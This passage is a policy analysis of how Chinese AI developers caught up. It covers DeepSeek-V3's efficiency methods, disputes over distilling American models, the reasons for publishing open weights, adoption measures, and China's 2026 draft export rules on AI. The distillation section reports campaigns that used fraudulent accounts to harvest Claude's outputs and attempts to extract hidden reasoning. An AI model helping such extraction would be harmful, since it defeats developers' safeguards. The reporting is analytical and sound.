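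A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the figure would have been 18 times as high.

A well-known weakness of this design is that the router may keep choosing the same few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different solution. The router scores each expert on how well it suits the token, adds a bias to each score, and picks the eight experts with the highest totals. After each training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused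 ones. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones.

Most of this refined existing work. A note from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), traces the mixture of experts through Google's translation model GShard in 2020 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and concludes that V3's architecture built on earlier work. The 8-bit training was newer, since DeepSeek says nobody had shown before that it worked on such a large model.

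DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for China to comply with the American export rules of 2022. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the training cost $5.576 million. Nearly all of that went on the initial training, which used 2,048 chips for a little under two months. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the design, algorithms and data from this figure, though many people took it for the price of building the company's models. The figure also leaves out salaries and the reinforcement learning that later produced R1. V3's final training stage used an early R1-type model to improve V3's reasoning, and the $10,000 listed for that stage can hardly include the cost of training the earlier model.

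DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is reasonable for comparing one training run with another, but it is a poor measure of the cost of reaching the frontier. A leader has to pay for many failed experiments, and a follower can skip some of them because it knows what worked. Those savings would show up in the research budget, which DeepSeek didn't publish.

### Dozens of developers copying one another

By 2026 Chinese developers had taken these methods much further. According to Brookings, DeepSeek's V3.2 reduces the computation needed for long texts with "sparse attention", in which each token draws on a selection of the earlier tokens instead of all of them. Alibaba and Moonshot have concentrated on quantization, which stores a model's weights as less precise numbers. A model of V3's size takes up about 1.3 terabytes in 16-bit numbers and about a quarter of that in 4-bit ones. Moonshot applies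 quantization during training, so the finished model works well in the smaller format. On November 23, 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

These methods spread quickly because developers publish them. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a design much like DeepSeek-V3's, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family also includes mixture-of-experts models. Imitation among Chinese companies may affect China's lag as much as imitation of American ones, since only one Chinese company has to work out each new American method.

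It also makes the field easy to enter. Gul gives the example of Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026. By the end of that month, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The phone maker Xiaomi launched its MiMo models in 2025 and within a year accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter. In early September Tencent's Hy4-preview was the most used model on the site, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. These rankings show that the skill of building a good model is no longer scarce in China, but not that these companies have reached the frontier, because developers often choose a model for its low price.

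### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is another way to catch up. Developers routinely distil their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used R1 to train several smaller models, which then reasoned better than their original versions. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. American developers' terms of service restrict this, though the practice isn't illegal in itself.

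A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that training on the output of US models had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI's o1 appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 of the model's answers, turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers because they pay for a difficult answer once and can keep reusing it.

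In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave detailed figures. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted examples of coding and of using software tools. DeepSeek also sought step-by-step reasoning, and it had Claude grade answers, which can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

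That same month, Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone, and OpenAI said that users connected with Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

The US government took up the complaint in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports.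 According to CyberScoop, the agencies inferred from this scale that distillation was a critical part of Chinese industrial policy.

China's embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Chen and Li report that the day after the advisory, the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard because American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters, but they made no concrete commitments.

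There is little doubt that Chinese developers have trained on American models' outputs, since some have published papers about it. How much they have used is less certain. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular companies, and in some cases to individual researchers, but outsiders can't check this. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it supports the chip controls and says its findings justify them. Chen and Li also complain, with some reason, that the September advisory offered no evidence.

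### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Brookings also calls distillation "likely only a partial factor".

R1 is a difficult case for the American view. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought, so DeepSeek couldn't simply collect them. R1-Zero learned by attempting problems with checkable answers, producing about 5.3 million answers of its own at 512 per training step. However, V3 may have picked up some of OpenAI's work indirectly before the reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek says that it used only ordinary web pages and e-books for V3's initial training, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's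 models.

The American view is stronger for the coding agents of 2026. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports Anthropic's test of how much its models' reasoning helps a distiller. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on only summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. The student with full reasoning therefore failed about 30% fewer tasks. Without the student's score before distillation, the test can't show how much distillation adds in total, but it suggests that a developer can still learn a good deal from summaries alone.

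The number of exchanges doesn't settle the question either way. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look tiny next to the trillions of tokens in its base model's training data, but the Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 good examples were worth training on.

The supply of this data suddenly shrank in the autumn of 2026, which created something closer to an experiment. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. In November, Z.ai missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on these defences, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This suggests that distillation was more than a minor convenience.

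On the other hand, Z.ai still released the much improved GLM-5.4 that month, and MiniMax, which had by far the most exchanges in Anthropic's February figures, more than doubled its index score with M4. They may have used data they had collected earlier. If so, the defences will mainly affect the models of 2027. On the present evidence, distillation explains a substantial part of how Chinese developers kept up in coding and agent work, but much less of how they learned to build reasoning models.

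### Where following breaks down

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but this did little to protect the model, because DeepSeek could train its own model to produce similar reasoning once it knew that the method worked. Hiding the reasoning is a better defence for long tasks, where good examples are expensive to make and correct answers are slow to check. This problem made R1 weak at software engineering, and training on worked examples from a leader's model is one way to overcome it.

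Blocking distillers also lost Anthropic a meaningful amount of revenue, since they are paying customers, and forced some legitimate developers to change their software, 许 reports. A defence by one company may only send distillers to another. After OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta, a person familiar with the company told Reuters. Tighter access would therefore work much better if all the leading developers adopted it. Kratsios expects better detection to undermine companies that build on distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He also concedes in his memo that distilled models don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). Government penalties have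 been light so far. By mid-October Washington had put no Chinese model company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

A shortage of computing power is harder to get around, because a follower that knows the method still needs chips to run it. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, and The Information found these chips decisive for Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Since November 19, the US has required a licence to supply American chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. V3, a small model by today's standards, was trained on 2,048 H800s. If an H100 is about as fast as an H800, 750 H100s would need almost five months for the same initial training.

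Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed insiders, and companies have reasons to blame delays on Washington. A longer interval would substantially increase a follower's lag behind the leader. If each new model matches what the leader had four months earlier, a follower that releases every six months is four months behind on release day and ten months behind just before its next release, or seven months on average. With yearly releases, the lag grows to 16 months before each new model and averages ten.

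Competition among Chinese developers reduces this problem if their releases are staggered, because China's lag depends on its best model at the time. It helps much less if the same shortage delays all of them. Z.ai is partly protected because it has begun to switch on a data centre that uses Chinese chips. Moonshot is more exposed, and Constantin reports that it is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

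Even with enough chips, a follower can't start imitating a model until it knows about it. DeepSeek responded to o1 about four months after the announcement, but OpenAI had been developing the method for some time before that. If leaders keep their best models private for longer, as some now do, imitation starts later. A follower can shorten the delay after an announcement through skill and hard work, but it can reduce the delay before the announcement only by doing the original research itself.

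### Chinese methods that others adopted

Some of that original research already comes from China, and GRPO is the clearest example. Researchers at Meta used it in SWE-RL, a project covered in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), to train models to repair software. The method has entered a standard textbook, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) still used it to study which problems a model learns most from. *Assembly of Experts* describes how the German company TNG combined DeepSeek's published weights into new models. According to Chen and Li, nearly 200 American startups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. ByteDance's Seedance is among the most capable video generators, Gul writes, so in some fields Chinese companies are hardly followers.

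This shows that Chinese developers do more than copy. But most of the methods that others adopted make models cheaper to train or run. In none of these cases did a Chinese general-purpose model show a major new ability first, with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google then racing to reproduce it. American companies could be borrowing more than is visible, because they publish little about how they build their best models. Chinese developers publish a great deal, so a study of public documents will tend to find Chinese borrowing and miss American borrowing.

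### What following shows about intent

Fast following counts against the strongest version of concession, because a company that had given up on advanced AI would not train a model with three trillion parameters, the size planned for GLM-5.5. It is much less useful for distinguishing balancing from an attempt to overtake, since both begin with catching up.

The choice of training method is slightly more informative about a developer's aims. Distillation can keep a developer close behind the leaders, but a model trained only on another model's answers is unlikely to surpass it. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers doesn't have this limit. DeepSeek chose it for R1-Zero partly because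 it thought human examples would hold the model back, so it at least wanted to be able to go beyond what others had shown it.

The state's interest in distillation looks more modest. The documents that Reuters reviewed show Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. They contain no instruction to companies to distil American models. A factory needs a small model that does its job reliably, and it makes little difference whether that model was distilled from the best in the world or from one released six months earlier.

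## Why Chinese developers publish their models' weights

Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models for free, although training a frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million, according to Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026). Their paper for the Takshashila Institution in India, *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, offers five explanations: training costs less in China, open models bring prestige, they hurt American companies that charge for access, Chinese banks and governments can absorb losses, and free models create demand for the cloud services and hardware that China sells.

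Cheap training and cheap capital explain how a company can afford to give a model away, but not why it would want to. The money spent on training is gone whether or not the company publishes the weights. If it publishes them, it loses customers who would otherwise have paid, so it must expect to gain something worth more than that revenue.

### From Llama to Kimi K3

Many Chinese developers began by building on Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford brief. Alibaba soon became the most prolific Chinese publisher of open-weight models, releasing more than 100 in its Qwen2.5 family in 2024. Early releases often came with restrictions, such as Alibaba's limits on the use of its largest Qwen2.5 model and DeepSeek's on large-scale commercial use of V3. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which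 lets anyone use, change and resell a model, and Alibaba chose a similarly permissive licence for Qwen3 that April.

Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models. Moonshot had already changed its position. In March 2024 its founder, Yang Zhilin, had said that giving away a leading model "would very likely be irrational" and that laggards might do it to stir things up. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, the company decided to open later models because the response to its first Kimi model, which was closed, was so poor. It published the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025.

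Alibaba kept its largest models, called Max, closed for longer and sold access to them through its cloud. This changed in the summer of 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and released the weights on July 27, along with some of the software it uses to run the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Within days of the launch, Alibaba said it would open its next flagship too. It began selling access to Qwen3.8-Max on August 3 (Alibaba, 2026) and released the weights on August 13, according to Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026).

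Qwen's model card describes this as the first open release of a Max-class model, but Alibaba kept some features for the paid version. The published version handles only text and always reasons at length before it answers. The paid version also accepts images, can answer directly, and has built-in tools.

Meta, by contrast, has moved away from publishing its models' weights. It withheld the most powerful version of Llama 4 in 2025, and Luong notes that by the end of that year reports suggested its next flagship would be closed. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its best ones private. Chinese companies therefore had little American competition for developers who wanted the strongest model they could download.

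The number of releases also grew quickly. By Luong's count from Epoch AI's database, Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while American ones rose from 213 to 622. Chinese officials claimed 1,509 in July 2025, well ahead of the United States. Some counts include adaptations of other developers' models, which may explain much of the difference.

### Users who would not buy a Chinese service

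Many foreign companies are reluctant to send confidential data to servers that a Chinese company controls. If they have the weights, they can run the model on their own machines or rent it from an American host. Nathan Lambert, a former researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks practical needs like this best explain why Chinese developers first began publishing their weights. He argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that they had to publish to get adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. Moonshot's history fits this account. Few people in the United States had heard of the company until programmers found that its open models were cheap and good at coding.

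Open weights remove only part of the distrust. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), the Stanford computer scientist James Landay warns that users may not know what is in a model when its training data and history are secret. Luong reports that American government testers found DeepSeek's open models more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones.

A related explanation is that Chinese developers are short of chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it couldn't meet demand. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a company "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. Customers whom Moonshot can't serve can still use its model elsewhere, and some may pay Moonshot later.

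Kotasthane and colleagues call this explanation a myth. They argue that if it were right, companies with few chips would publish their models and companies with many would keep theirs closed. Yet Alibaba has China's largest cloud business and publishes more models than anyone. They add that many Chinese data centres are partly idle.

Their test is a good one, but it gives a different answer when applied to each company's best model. Alibaba kept its best model closed until August 2026, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, with far fewer chips, had been publishing their flagships since 2025. That is close to the pattern they say a shortage would produce. Idle data centres are also weak evidence against a shortage, because spare capacity in a distant province may not suit a model as large as K3. Still, Moonshot had promised K3's weights before the rush of subscribers, so the strain from that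 rush can't have caused the decision. Chan thinks limited computing power makes openness more attractive but doesn't fully explain it, which seems about right.

### Undercutting American prices

When several companies can host the same model, competition should push its price towards the cost of running it. Customers will then pay extra for a closed American model only if it is clearly better. Kotasthane and colleagues think Chinese openness is partly meant to lower American profits, leaving less money for the next generation of models. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Lambert agrees that lower earnings would leave closed developers with less to reinvest and reduce their value to investors, but doubts that the effect is strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world.

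A company that downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of research but still pays to run the model every time someone uses it, as Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a host needs about 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold them.

K3 also shows that open weights need not start a price war. On release day, seven companies offered the model through OpenRouter, and most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). K3 was cheap next to its American rivals, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) puts its price at a third of Claude Fable 5's. Alibaba charged foreign customers even less for Qwen3.8-Max, at $2 and $6, as Zhang reports in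 *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). But Moonshot and Alibaba set those prices for their own services, and they could have charged just as little for closed models.

So far the damage to American companies looks limited. Kotasthane and colleagues accept that American developers can still charge a premium, and by December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol was completing index tasks for less money than the leading Chinese models. There is also little sign that Chinese companies publish weights to ruin their rivals. The closest evidence is Yang's remark about laggards stirring things up, but Yang made it while explaining why Moonshot's model was closed.

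### Outside improvements, engineers and reputation

Luong's first loop depends on outsiders' adaptations feeding into later models, and there are examples of such borrowing. DeepSeek trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's answers and says the result outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance adapted another Qwen model to caption videos, and in late 2025 its version was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The investor Kai-Fu Lee compares the Chinese developers to a study group.

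It is less clear how much the original developer benefits. Jin and colleagues found that the best versions adapted by other people often matched or beat the official releases. The advantage was largest for small models and shrank as models grew, so outside adaptation helps least near the frontier. Yang said in August 2025 that openness doesn't improve Moonshot's base model but can bring in customers, such as a start-up that builds a legal assistant on K2. That start-up has no obligation to share what it learns with Moonshot.

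Ideas can also spread without weights. In late 2024, academic researchers introduced Gated DeltaNet, a method that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. By the summer of 2026, Moonshot was using a similar design in K3, and Alibaba was using Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of Qwen3.8's layers. Papers and code are enough to pass on a method like this, so the wish to share research better explains why companies publish technical reports than why they publish weights.

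Reputation is a more convincing reason for publishing the weights themselves, because outsiders can check a company's claims about a model they can run. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing earned the company respect. Respect helps a start-up attract engineers and investors, but the benefit is hard to measure because a strong model attracts both even if its weights are closed. Moonshot, which switched from a closed model to open ones, is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, but its open models were also better.

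### Whether free models can pay for themselves

Alibaba has the clearest way to make money from a free model. Some developers who try Qwen build products on it, and some of those products run on Alibaba's cloud. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, says open source will "drive demand for AI" and hence for computing. The company's cloud revenue grew by 34% in the quarter to September 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers who use free Qwen models, but they don't separate Qwen's effect from the general rise in demand for AI. Developers can also run Qwen on Amazon's cloud, and then Alibaba may earn nothing. But the open version of Qwen3.8 lacks some features, which gives customers a reason to use Alibaba's own service.

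DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business and appear to rely more on helping clients install models on other companies' machines. Meinhardt and colleagues report that at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had added versions of DeepSeek's models to their systems by March 2025, but they think it is still uncertain how profitable any of these strategies will be.

Moonshot has started to charge the companies that host its models. K2's licence required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Under K3's licence, any company that sells access to models must sign an agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. Interconnected observes that the threshold is low enough to cover almost every cloud company, and Moonshot probably gets a share of their revenue. Businesses that run K3 only for their own staff still pay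 nothing.

By a rough calculation, hosts would have to process about 167 trillion tokens with K3 for Moonshot's share of their revenue to cover the model's training. This assumes that training cost $200 million, that users send three tokens for each one they receive, and that Moonshot gets a fifth of what hosts charge. The average price is then $6 per million tokens, of which Moonshot receives $1.20. By comparison, OpenRouter's study of its own traffic covered 100 trillion tokens. Moonshot also earns money from subscriptions and from selling access directly, so its share of hosts' revenue needn't cover the whole training cost, but a model has only about six months before its successor arrives.

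The new licence also has a political drawback. American hosts could use earlier Kimi models without a deal with Moonshot, and it was doubtful whether Washington could legally stop them. A signed contract with a Chinese company is much easier to prohibit.

Alibaba can probably justify giving models away because they help it sell computing, but companies that only make models haven't shown that they can justify it. K3's licence suggests that Moonshot found unrestricted openness too expensive. Cheap capital can keep such companies going until they find a better source of income. Provincial governments pay 20% to 50% of some companies' cloud costs for training, and investors have put large sums into the leading start-ups. With 820 language models registered in China by early 2026, many of the weaker companies will probably run out of money before they find that income.

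### What the adoption figures count

Chinese open models have spread widely, but every available measure covers only one kind of use. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), a study of scientific papers, is the most careful.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | China 17.1%, US 15.8% | How much anyone used the model afterwards | Meinhardt and colleagues |
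| Hugging Face downloads, year to July 2026 | China 41% | The same | Xinhua |
| New adapted models on Hugging Face, September 2025 | 63% built on Chinese models | Adaptations that companies keep private | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, late 2025 | Chinese open models nearly 30%, up from 1.2% a year earlier | Direct customers of OpenAI and others, and private servers | Kotasthane and colleagues |
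| Visits to leading chatbot sites, August 2025 | US 93% | Programmers' access and private servers | Luong |
| Papers that use one model family, January to June 2026 | Chinese open models about 27% | Most commercial use, and research not yet published | Dunivin |

Downloads are the weakest guide to how much people use a model. An automated system may download the same file thousands of times, and a company that downloads it once may serve a million customers. Small models also dominate the totals, because few people have the hardware for large ones. Some time after its release, the Hugging Face page for the open version of Qwen3.8 showed 978 downloads in the previous month. The rise from 17.1% to 41% probably reflects real growth, but the two figures may not cover the same set of models. Xinhua repeats a claim that Chinese models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. This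 is hard to reconcile with the figure of just over one billion for Qwen, the most popular family, unless the larger total includes other sites or counts downloads differently.

OpenRouter measures actual use, but its customers are developers who can switch models easily and often look for a low price. It also counts tokens rather than spending, which favours cheap models. Luong repeats an investor's estimate that 80% of American start-ups use Chinese base models. According to Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, the investor, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was guessing about companies in the firm's portfolio, so the figure is weak evidence about start-ups in general.

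Dunivin used software to search the full text of 21 million papers for the names of models. The software checked that a word such as "Gemini" referred to AI, and separated models the researchers had used from ones they had only mentioned. It also removed statements about using AI to help write the paper. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin concentrates on the 40% that used a single model family, because researchers who compare many models aren't really choosing between them.

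In these single-family papers, the share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in the first half of 2026. The share using open-weight models also reached 44%, and 61% of those papers used Chinese models, mostly Qwen. Use of Meta's Llama declined over the last year of the period.

After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open model in 2026, against 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. For other open models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%. Chinese researchers therefore weren't choosing openness for its own sake, or they would have used more Western open models as well. They may prefer Qwen for its ability in Chinese, its price or how easy it is to get, but the study doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The country estimates are less reliable than the overall shares because Dunivin could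 find an institution's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

Jin and colleagues, by contrast, found that researchers in China and the United States engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. The two results are probably compatible. Among papers that use several model families, Qwen appears in 62% and GPT in 65%, so Qwen has become a standard model to test almost everywhere, but researchers outside China seem much less likely to rely on it alone. Jin and colleagues also found hardly any mention of Chinese models in American patents, although company researchers often cite them in papers. They suspect that lawyers prefer not to disclose the models.

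### Companies or Beijing

Lambert argued in 2025 that Chinese companies probably chose openness themselves, to catch up and win users quickly. Lambert also argued that AI was a fringe issue for the Chinese government until DeepSeek's success, but this goes too far, since Beijing had a national AI plan in 2017 that promoted open source. Still, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the plan's drafters can't have had today's models in mind, because the Google paper that led to large language models had come out only days earlier.

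The order of events supports the second part of Lambert's claim. Officials praised open source in their plans for years while Baidu kept its models closed, and Baidu changed course only after R1 showed how much attention an open model could attract. Meinhardt and colleagues say that permissive releases put competitive pressure on other developers to follow. They also find that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that the premier, Li Qiang, invited Liang to a symposium only after V3 made the company known.

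The same timing also weakens the argument that American containment led Chinese developers to publish their weights. Washington restricted chip sales in October 2022, but Baidu kept its models closed until June 2025 and Alibaba kept its Max models closed until August 2026. If the restrictions had been the main cause, these companies would probably have released them sooner. The evidence from Jin and colleagues mostly concerns people who use open software, and it is more persuasive about them than about developers. They also found that Chinese policy documents link openness to self-reliance, as well as to wider participation and common technical standards. Containment therefore better explains why Chinese users and officials value open models than why any particular company published one.

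The state has played a larger role since 2025. The city of Beijing set a target of three to five advanced base models and 100 good industry models by the end of 2025, and said it would encourage open-source ones. National policy encourages universities to count open-source contributions when they assess researchers. Li Qiang praised open-source innovation in the summer of 2025, and Xi Jinping called for it in a speech on July 17, 2026. Alibaba announced that it would open Qwen3.8 that weekend. Political encouragement could have changed Alibaba's decision, but Moonshot had launched K3 the day before the speech, which gave Alibaba a strong commercial reason to do so.

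Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that Beijing saw that a trend it hadn't started was useful and decided to amplify it. This is more plausible than the idea that openness is a coherent doctrine, which they present as the conclusion of Luong's paper, though Luong leaves that question open. Webster adds that the government could have stopped any of these releases, so it at least tolerated each one. He also notes that Xi's speech called for security and control alongside openness, a tension that Beijing has to manage in its 2026 rules on AI exports.

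### What openness says about China's aims

Concession hardly explains why companies would train models as large as K3 and then give them away. Balancing explains the domestic side of openness well. Chinese laboratories, companies and local governments now have capable models that they can keep running whatever Washington decides, and Dunivin's figures show that many Chinese researchers use them. Abroad, open models support China's offer to share AI with poorer countries. But they give Beijing limited leverage over those countries, because it cannot take back weights they have already downloaded and could only threaten to withhold the next version.

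The argument that openness is part of a bid to overtake rests on Yang's point that a leader would be foolish to give its best model away. Lambert thinks most Chinese developers, like OpenAI and Anthropic, want to build the most capable AI they can. Such a company would publish its weights to grow while it was behind, and publish less as it neared the lead. The summer of 2026 was an early test, because Chinese models were closer to the frontier than at almost any time before. Moonshot still published K3, and Alibaba opened more than it ever had. The practice continued after the summer with Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was also open-weight.

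This is only modest evidence against an imminent turn to secrecy, because K3 ranked third in the world, Moonshot tightened its licence, and Alibaba kept features for paying customers. Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions from about late 2028, once fewer Chinese developers remain and more foreign customers depend on Chinese clouds. They acknowledge, as a reason for doubt, that China never restricted solar panel exports after it came to dominate that market. But the comparison is imperfect, because a solar company earns money on every panel it exports, while Moonshot earns nothing when a foreign business runs K3 on its own machines. A Chinese developer that took the lead would therefore have much more to gain from closing its models than a solar company had from withholding exports.

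## China's 2026 export rules for advanced AI

On July 7, 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. The commerce ministry had discussed the limits over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to Fortune (2026), the talks covered both open and closed models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also discussed restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups, and treating leaks or theft of the technology as a national security offence. Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI.

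The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting companies about training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Yet Asia Society found that the heads of Chinese developers were saying that month that the government had not pressured them to close their models. Both accounts may be true, since officials can ask a company about a possible rule without telling it what to do in the meantime.

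### A draft list and a duty to register

The commerce and science ministries published their proposal on October 16 as Announcement No. 48. Only one of its two parts is still a draft.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Of these, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Xinhua's question-and-answer piece with the ministry. Companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its translation of the 2025 catalogue. They can apply for a licence to export restricted ones. The public had until November 15 to comment on the draft. The announcement gives no date for the final catalogue, which apparently had not come out by early December.

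The other part, a duty to register, took effect on the day of publication and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires a company to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad, or lets a foreign party take over the technology's owner. The ministry can also require registration in other cases. The company has to name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value of the deal. The registration duty also covers exports that had begun but not finished by October 16.

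Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) points out that registration is not a licence. So far, it doesn't seem to have stopped anyone from releasing or licensing models. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had registered the open release and foreign licensing of some of its models. According to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, DeepSeek had also registered, and both companies had since published and licensed models.

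The takeover provision covers more than the models themselves. In April China's planning agency had demanded that Meta undo its purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese founders, according to a headline listed with Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). In May Bloomberg reported that senior AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, though Reuters could not verify this (Ghosh, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). If the report is right, officials were trying to keep skilled people and promising companies in China before they wrote any rule about models.

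### The three tests for a large model

A model would need an export licence if it met any one of three tests, which Token Runner sets out from the annex to the announcement:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
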